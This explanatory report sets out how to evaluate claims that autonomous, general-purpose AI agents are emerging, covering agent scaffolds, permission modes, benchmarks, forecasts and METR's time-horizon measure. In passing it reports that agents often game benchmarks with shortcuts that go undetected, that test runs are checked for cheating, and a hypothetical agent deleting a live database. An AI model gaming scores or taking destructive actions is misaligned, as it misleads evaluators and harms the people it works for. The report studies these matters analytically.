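# How to judge whether capable, autonomous, general-purpose AI agents are emerging

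## What an AI agent is, and how ability, permission and use differ

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions toward a goal and reacting to the results. When asked why customers can't log in to a website, a chatbot suggests things to try, while an agent searches the website's code, changes it and runs it to see whether the change worked. Companies began selling agents on a large scale in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the biggest products had tens of millions of weekly users. Many people now claim that capable, autonomous, general-purpose agents are emerging, meaning systems that do varied work well with little human help. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary, partly because people often mistake evidence about one thing, such as how many people use an agent, for evidence about another, such as how good the agent is.

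The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found that it may refer to a system that merely calls a tool or to one that pursues an objective over many steps. The two companies whose agents come up most often in this report also define it differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stresses that the model directs its own steps and its own use of tools. Anthropic's definition is more useful for judging whether such agents are emerging, because anyone with the logs can see whether a model chose its own steps. A definition shouldn't settle in advance whether a system independently accomplishes tasks, since that is the question in dispute.

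### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it can't open a file or send an email, and it retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it must resend the whole conversation each time. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts.

A tool is any function that the scaffold lets the model request in its output. The programmer Simon Willison gives a weather lookup as an example in *How coding agents work*. The scaffold begins the model's input, the prompt, with a note that the model can look up the weather by writing a particular line with a city's name in it. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes that line. The scaffold detects it, fetches the weather, adds "61°, Partly cloudy" to the prompt and calls the model again so that it can answer.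 Coding agents usually have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful tools run code or commands on the user's computer.

Anthropic's guide for developers follows its coding agent, Claude Code, through a small repair. The user asks it to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.)

1. The model requests a command that runs the tests. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the prompt: three failures.
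2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests, and the scaffold adds both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts, then another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a short message reporting the fix and requests no tool. The scaffold treats a reply without a tool request as the end of the job and hands control back to the user.

Nobody specified the edit in advance; it depended on what the files contained. If the tests had failed again, the new errors would have gone into the prompt and the loop would have continued. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing in it confirms that the work is finished or correct. Here the tests provide that check, but an agent that drafts a legal memo has no such test to run.

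The scaffold carries messages, but it also affects the outcome. A developer can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this job before the edit. If the scaffold blocks a tool request, the model receives the refusal as its result and typically tries another route or reports that it can't continue. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which makes the prompt longer. A model can handle only so much text at once (its context window), so the scaffold eventually replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can get lost this way. When an agent forgets its instructions halfway through a long job, the cause may therefore be a poor summary rather than a poor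 model.

### Chatbots and fixed scripts

A chatbot can use the same model as an agent, but a person has to do the scaffold's work. The person carries out what the chatbot suggests, then tells it what happened.

A fixed script acts, but it is not an agent, because its programmer chose the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes "workflows", in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer wrote beforehand, from agents, in which the model chooses the path as it goes. A program that has a model write advertising copy and then always has it translate the copy is a workflow, however capable the model. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) traces this idea, which is older than language models, to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote in their textbook that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what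 it perceives and learns for itself.

A product's name is weak evidence of what happened in any one session, because real products don't always fit these categories. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) treat ChatGPT as a chatbot and Codex as an agent in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by OpenAI and outside economists. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes browses the web or runs code, and that some Codex sessions are plain conversation.

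### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how much work an agent does between human interventions, meaning the times a person corrects, redirects or unblocks it. Generality is the range of work it can do without anyone rebuilding it for each kind. Both come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A chess engine chooses every move of a game without help but can't do anything else. A chatbot can discuss tax law, translate a poem and explain a rash, but it waits for a person after every reply.

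In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade real systems on autonomy and generality, as well as on the complexity of their goals and their power to affect their surroundings. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, above the ChatGPT of 2022 for autonomy and well below it for generality. Waymo's self-driving car gets a higher grade for autonomy than either, but all its tasks are part of driving. These grades are judgment calls and could be disputed. AlphaGo, for example, needs people to start and stop its games, and a game of Go is a small, closed world. Still, it seems right to grade autonomy and generality separately, because a strong record on one is very little evidence of the other. The claim that general-purpose autonomous agents are emerging requires both in the same system.

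Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and scaffold. Giving a chatbot's model a browser and a command line can quickly increase its autonomy without changing the model. So a statement about Claude's or GPT's autonomy is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

### What an agent can do, may do and does

People often confuse an agent's ability, permission and use. Ability is what the agent can do, permission is what its users allow it to do, and use is what they actually have it do.

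A hypothetical small firm has a bug-fixing agent like the one above. In March, the agent can handle routine bugs, but it must ask before every edit, and the firm gives it only login problems. In April, the supplier installs a stronger model that could rebuild the whole payment system. The agent's ability has increased, but it still asks before every edit and still gets only login problems. In May, the chief engineer lets it edit without asking, which changes only its permission. In June, with the same model and settings, the team starts having it write release notes as well, which widens its use. An outsider who looked only at how often the agent worked unsupervised would date the improvement in ability to May, when it actually happened in April.

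Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks before each file edit or command. In Auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. According to Anthropic, recent versions start in Auto mode, whereas older versions did so only on certain subscription plans. For users on the other plans who keep the default, a software update let the agent do more without asking, without changing the model.

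Use also varies among people with access to the same agent. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly all of OpenAI's own staff used Codex, compared with a minority of people in other organisations and few individual account holders, though all had access to it. They argue that the three groups would look more alike if ability alone drove adoption. OpenAI's staff are an odd comparison group, since they face no usage limits and know the models unusually well. But neither advantage is a property of the agent, so both illustrate how use can differ when the agent's ability is the same.

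Anthropic goes further and thinks that permission and use generally lag behind ability, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it reported that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code had been growing smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. If ability were the only cause, one would expect such jumps. This evidence is only suggestive, because several possible causes were changing at once. The number of users was growing fast over the same months, and Claude Code was also getting better at the hardest tasks that Anthropic's own staff gave it. Even if permission and use lag behind ability on average, many individual users could still trust an agent with more than it can do.

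Users can give an agent more permission and still supervise it. Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. They stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

### Benchmarks, and who can check the answer

Most evidence about ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that testers can compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, collects real problems from public software projects. An agent gets a description of a problem and has to change the code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

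Once the best agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, researchers call it saturated, because its scores no longer show how much the agents differ. If one agent solves 97 tasks out of 100 and its successor solves 98, the successor might be slightly better or vastly better. Progress may therefore continue after scores level off near the maximum. A near-perfect score also doesn't show that agents have mastered the occupation the tasks came from, since the tasks are only a sample, and usually a tidy one. Scores can also overstate ability. Lassiter and Bent note, in discussing earlier work on agent testing, that agents often find shortcuts to a high score and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise these shortcuts.

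Automated scoring works only for checkable tasks, those whose success a program can verify. In judgment tasks, such as business strategy and most research, quality can be assessed only by an informed person or only after a long delay. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) describes a researcher named Hall who had an agent update an existing paper. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses, made the figures and drafted the text. Hall then had a graduate student audit the work by hand. The agent had missed some of the data it needed and miscoded some of the rest, and Hall concluded that it needed close oversight from someone at doctoral level. This is one anecdote, but it shows why such work is hard to judge, because a finished draft with figures and tables looks much the same whether or not the data behind it are complete.

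Many jobs need both automated checks and human judgment. Anthropic observes that tests can verify that code works, but a person still has to review whether it suits the larger system. A project's maintainers might reject a repair that passes every test.

Being able to check a result helps the agent as well as the tester. In the auth.ts example, the model used the failing tests to find where to look and then to see whether its edit had worked. An agent on a judgment task gets no such feedback while it works. So the tasks that are easiest to measure are probably also the ones agents do best, and anyone who relies on benchmarks alone will tend to overrate agents on other tasks.

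### A short history of agent products

Programmers had the loop working by the spring of 2023. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released that March, took a goal in plain language, had OpenAI's GPT-4 model break it into smaller tasks and worked through them using a web browser and files. BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Its creator, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, told Fortune (2023) that he had set out to automate the work of a start-up founder and only later realised that his program was better suited to lists of tasks. Both projects drew enormous attention but weren't much use. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried them and couldn't find one practical job that they did well. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that AutoGPT often got stuck repeating itself. The loop is easy to write (Willison reckons that a simple one takes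 a few dozen lines of code), but the models of 2023 weren't good enough to stay on course inside it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. In July of that year, the company launched ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for paying subscribers, for example to build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, relying on a person with knowledge of the product, reported that it peaked at about four million weekly users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. The same person said people didn't quite know what to do with it. The Decoder, in *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, also cited slowness, unreliability and security problems. Some of these reasons concern the agent's ability and some concern its users, and the drop in numbers doesn't show which mattered more.

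Coding agents did better, though not immediately. Codex came out in April 2025, but OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT remained the default even inside the company for the first few months. Use grew in 2026. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. By June, about a fifth of Codex users were office workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

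OpenAI followed them on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) describes it as splitting a brief into steps, working for hours at a time across a person's files and apps, and producing spreadsheets, slides and documents. By the end of September it and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). As described, ChatGPT Work isn't very different from ChatGPT Agent, or from what AutoGPT attempted in 2023. Better models surely account for part of its warmer reception. But at launch it also connected to software that offices already used, and its users had spent a year getting used to delegating, so we can't tell from its user count alone how much more able the agent has become.

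## Stating the claim and fixing the evidence in advance

The claim that "capable, autonomous, general-purpose agents are emerging" is hard to disprove because "capable" has no threshold and "emerging" has no deadline. A believer can count every new product as support and attribute every failure to the technology being new, while a sceptic can raise the standard each time an agent meets it. Before looking at the evidence, evaluators therefore need to write down what agents would have to do, and by when, for the claim to count as true.

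Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often too vague, and published a scenario full of dated, numerical predictions. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the forecast quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure was an average over categories of prediction, and the median over individual predictions was 84%. They gave reasons for preferring the lower figure, but because the result depends on the scoring rule, it's safer to choose that in advance too.

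### Published scales and the cases they get wrong

Several groups have published scales that could supply thresholds for the claim. The best known is from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on performance and generality. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most tasks.) The lowest performance level, "Emerging", is roughly that of an unskilled person. Higher levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The top level is "Superhuman". A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall in September 2023, though it already wrote short essays and simple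 code at the Competent level.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, so a high level doesn't imply that a system can work alone. A chatbot that answered questions better than the median professional in most fields could count as Competent even if it lost track of any job longer than an hour. Applying the phrase "most tasks" also requires an agreed list of tasks, and nobody has one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, adds that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

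*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. An observer can only watch the agent and switch it off.

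These levels describe an agent's design, regardless of its ability. Feng and colleagues accept that a fairly weak agent can run unsupervised if its tasks are simple enough. They also describe two agents that have different levels but are about equally risky in practice. One earns money entirely by itself, while the other needs its user to click "approve" once.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals, then feedback, then more hands-on help, until the agent passes. Its autonomy level depends on the least help it needed to pass. This comes much closer to testing the claim about agents. But an agent designed to wait for approval will fail the first round however capable it is, so testers who want to measure ability should turn off optional approvals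 beforehand.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI agents with four grades, each out of 5. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 for autonomy, generality and "efficacy", and a 4 for goal complexity. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Claude's generality grade is the same as ChatGPT-3.5's and its autonomy grade is the same as AlphaGo's, which suggests that the steps are too coarse to track progress between models. The grades also don't include success rates. The profiles divide environments into simulated, physical and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people, so an agent that deletes a company's live database doesn't fit any category.

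Researchers can also grade autonomy without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three researchers read the code of ten applications made with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They scored what each application could do, how isolated it was, how its agents interacted, how often it consulted a person and how visible its actions were. Seven of the ten got the top autonomy score for rarely or never consulting a person. The raters agreed fairly well overall (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on what actions an application could take (0.30). This method avoids the expense and risk of running the agent, but raters can't tell from code whether the agent finishes its work. An agent that never asks for help gets a high score even if it gets stuck in a loop, as AutoGPT did in 2023.

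### A ladder of three claims

A claim about capable autonomous agents needs thresholds for at least four things: task length (the time a skilled person would need), task variety, success rate and how much help the agent gets. The table gives these thresholds for three claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Task length | Range of work | Reliability | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can do a day's programming | 8 hours | Software tasks that tests can check | 50% of tasks succeed | At most one intervention in the median task |
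| 2. Agents can do a day's office work | 8 hours | Software plus computer work from at least five other occupations, including judgment tasks | 80% in each occupation | No intervention in at least 80% of tasks |
| 3. Agents can work alone for a week on most things | 40 hours | Most kinds of computer work, including kinds the developer didn't prepare for | 90% in each kind | None after the first instructions, except permissions and passwords |

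Other numbers would also be reasonable. Claims 1 and 2 use the same task length because the step between them is meant to test range and reliability. Claim 3 implies the other two, but not the other way round. Most disputes about whether agents "work" are probably between people who have different claims in mind.

The claims would be nearly meaningless without specifying both reliability and the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that the figure will be hours or days. If that's right, one agent could easily meet claim 1 and still fail claim 3, even on programming tasks alone.

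Each claim also needs a date and a test procedure. For example, one could claim that by 31 December 2026, at least one agent on public sale will meet the thresholds on tasks that someone other than its developer drew from real jobs, with one attempt per task and abandoned tasks counted as failures. If a claim lacks these details, critics have to supply them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a testable version of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 before putting its probability at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but says it would have been better if the company had also made predictions about the steps on the way.

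### How much an observation should count

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect on someone's beliefs:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

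Suppose someone gives claim 2 a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. An agent then gets a high score on a new coding benchmark. They think a high score had an 80% chance if claim 2 is true and a 20% chance if it's false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. A low score would have had a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and cut their 20% to about 6%. A press release calling the agent a breakthrough has a ratio close to 1, since the company would have put it out either way.

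Now the agent gets a high score on a second coding benchmark, a result that, taken by itself, also has a ratio of 4. We can multiply by 4 again, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, only if the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. They probably aren't. If both benchmarks consist of tidy programming problems, an agent that is good at tidy programming and little else will do well on both.

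Suppose that claim 2 is true in 200 of 1,000 situations like this one and false in the other 800. The agent does well on the first benchmark in 160 of the true cases (80%) and 160 of the false ones (20%), so a good result there puts the probability of the claim at 50%. An agent that did well on the first benchmark does well on the second 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it's false. That leaves 144 true cases and 128 false ones, so a second good result raises the probability to 144/272, or 53%. Treating the second result as independent of the first would have raised it to 80%.

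In general, the first result contributes its own likelihood ratio, and the second contributes a ratio conditional on the first, here 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. So a high score on a new benchmark adds little evidence if an agent that had done well on the old ones would be likely to score high even if the claim were false. Passing a blind review of its work by accountants would probably be stronger evidence than a high score on a third coding benchmark, because an agent that could only program would be likely to fail the review.

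### Leading and lagging indicators

Leading indicators, such as benchmark scores and heavy use inside AI companies, move before a claim becomes true, or before most people could notice that it has. Lagging indicators, such as revenue and national productivity, move afterwards. Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment, because law, ethics or custom can hold back a system that works. That rule favours leading indicators, but they give more false alarms, because a system can score well on tests and still fail at useful work.

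The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has struggled to choose an indicator. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than have them work without AI. The group first used the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds about half the time, to predict when this milestone would arrive. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other indicators, revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and they prefer the second. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how fast the result doubles, so a rise from 1.25 times to 1.5 times counts as one doubling.

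A lagging indicator that hasn't moved yet is weak evidence against a recent change. If agents had met claim 2 last month, national productivity would look the same as if they hadn't, so flat productivity has a likelihood ratio near 1. Flat productivity five years later would count heavily against the claim.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman set a dated goal, saying he believed OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026. By the following summer, senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

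On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had met the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the results, and that nobody outside the company could check them.

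The definition is a problem even if every measurement is accurate. It specifies a task length and a range of work, but no success rate or limit on human direction. Taken literally, it includes a system that completed one such task after constant correction. OpenAI reported that in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. On that evidence, claim 2 would fail, since its tasks are at the top of that range. The evidence doesn't settle claim 1, because the median number of interventions could be one or several. The definition also includes tasks of a few days, which are longer than the ones OpenAI reported on.

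Much of the other evidence measured how much researchers used AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and OpenAI's research staff as a whole ran agents for 3.1 working days per human working day. These figures have a modest likelihood ratio because, although researchers probably wouldn't spend so much on useless agents, an agent that needs many retries also uses more hours and money. OpenAI acknowledged that such numbers are easy to collect and hard to interpret, and that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as the numbers rose. It also reported how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, which is more relevant, though an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

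OpenAI deserves some credit for its account, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. Most companies publish nothing comparable. The definition also makes the announcement less impressive than its headline, which counts in favour of OpenAI's honesty. But someone who doubted in 2025 that the company would build a research intern could read the whole post and reasonably remain unconvinced.

The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To make that goal easier to grade, it could now publish the types of task, the required success rate and the amount of help allowed, and have an outside group choose the tasks. Gear Live suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before. This is a lagging indicator and could have other causes, such as more computing power, but outsiders can observe it.

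### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

Ajeya Cotra made a forecast that was easier to prove wrong. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would report for software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

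On 5 March, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR, which Cotra had since joined, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 might have barely improved on Opus 4.5 or might already have passed the top of Cotra's original range. METR's task set was nearly saturated, and testers had guessed many of the human completion times for the longest tasks rather than measuring them. Cotra relied more on the individual results. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Agents had also written a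 C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. There were still ten months left in the year for agents to improve.

Changing one's mind quickly on such evidence seems right, and Cotra could say exactly how wrong the forecast looked because it included numbers. But the original forecast relied on a measure that was about to reach its upper limit. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test the new guess of 100 hours. A deeper problem is that long projects often break down into shorter ones. If an agent can do two weeks' work and other agents can divide a year-long project into two-week pieces, it's not clear what a time horizon of a year would mean. Cotra thought dividing projects this way would probably not work completely, but might work for a surprising number of software projects. A forecaster who names a number should therefore also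 say what evidence will count if nobody can measure it. One candidate, a METR colleague's suggestion that Cotra discusses, is the calendar time a large team of people would need.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change to the forecasts for two more advanced milestones.

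A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which goes well beyond claim 3. The forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

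Their most important evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. They were gaining about 29 points a year, up from 15. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup was 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

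Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches the arithmetic, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The result is sensitive to both inputs. If AI's share were 50%, the figure would be about 1.45, and if the overall acceleration were only 1.1, AI would have added less than a tenth. METR described the 80% as a guess. It also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version of the report omits its evidence for this.

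Even the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. This is strong evidence against that model, provided that METR's estimate is about right and some rival view made the result much more likely. If a rival had given it 40%, the likelihood ratio would be at least 10 in the rival's favour. Yet one of the new forecasts, a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, comes from the same model, restricted to the rare runs that match METR's figures. The forecasters couldn't firmly establish why the model had gone wrong, so that date is less reliable than its precision suggests.

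The simpler methods give later dates. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress points to July or September 2027, and engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028. The methods roughly agree, but this is another case of correlated evidence. The straight-line method and the restricted model both assume that the recent acceleration is real, and a third method extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. If something is unusual about Anthropic or the benchmarks in the index, several methods will be wrong together. Most of those benchmarks have clear goals and checkable answers, so they are a weak guide to the judgment that good research requires.

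The milestones will also be hard to observe, because no company will ever have to choose between its AI systems and the world's best researchers working without AI. The speed of progress is easier to check. If the index's growth slowed back towards 15 points a year in the first half of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

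## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Cotra's forecast was about METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish. METR introduced it in March 2025 and has since applied it to many of the leading models. It appeals to people because it expresses an agent's ability in units anyone can understand. A score of 61% means little to someone who doesn't know the test, whereas "succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours" gives at least a rough picture. The New York Times has compared METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say it helped start the campaign to slow AI development. Unlike a transistor count, each point on the chart is a statistical estimate, and every step in producing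 it can introduce error.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR first chooses a set of tasks. Most of the figures below use the set introduced in its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. That set has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from less than a minute to about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions, such as to implement a function, and a program that scores the result.

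A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR's web page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a single long task, since each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

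Next, METR times professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR ignores the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an estimate.

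Before testing the agent, staff try the model on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold and fix trivial failures. The agent then attempts every task in the main set six times, without human help and within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task in minutes and $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of success, the formula is

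$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, $\alpha$ is higher for better agents, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR finds the values that best match the runs, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero, and at 80% the odds are 4 to 1. The two time horizons are therefore

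$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad h_{80} = 2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent has $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Its 50% time horizon is $2^{7}$, or 128 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is $2^{4.69}$, or about 26 minutes. On the same curve, it has an 86% chance of finishing a 15-minute task and a 24% chance of finishing an eight-hour one. If the next model has $\alpha = 4.8$ and the same $\beta$, its 50% time horizon is $2^{8}$, or 256 minutes. At this $\beta$, each increase of 0.6 in $\alpha$ doubles the time horizon.

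To get a confidence interval, METR draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and repeats the calculation on each sample. This shows roughly how much the estimate would vary if METR had used other tasks of the same sort.

The logistic curve is used for convenience, and other shapes can fit about as well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially as human time increases. Both curves gave similar model rankings and roughly equal time horizons. But the values depended on whose solving times were used as the human baseline and which puzzles were included, so a time horizon describes an agent's performance on one benchmark, not a fixed property of the model.

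### Common misreadings

An agent's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can finish by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. On tasks that they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon may therefore finish a 12-hour task in a few hours. A long run also doesn't imply a long time horizon, because the agent may be stuck. The long stretches of uninterrupted work that Anthropic reported in Claude Code are therefore not measurements of its time horizon.

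An agent with a two-hour time horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Trying again therefore often won't help, but a user who has learned which tasks an agent can handle may get a success rate far above 50%.

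The tasks also come from a narrow range of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Even within software, an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace a programmer for a day. METR times people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need only half an hour. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and doing work that no program can score.

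### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR found in its original March 2025 paper that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.

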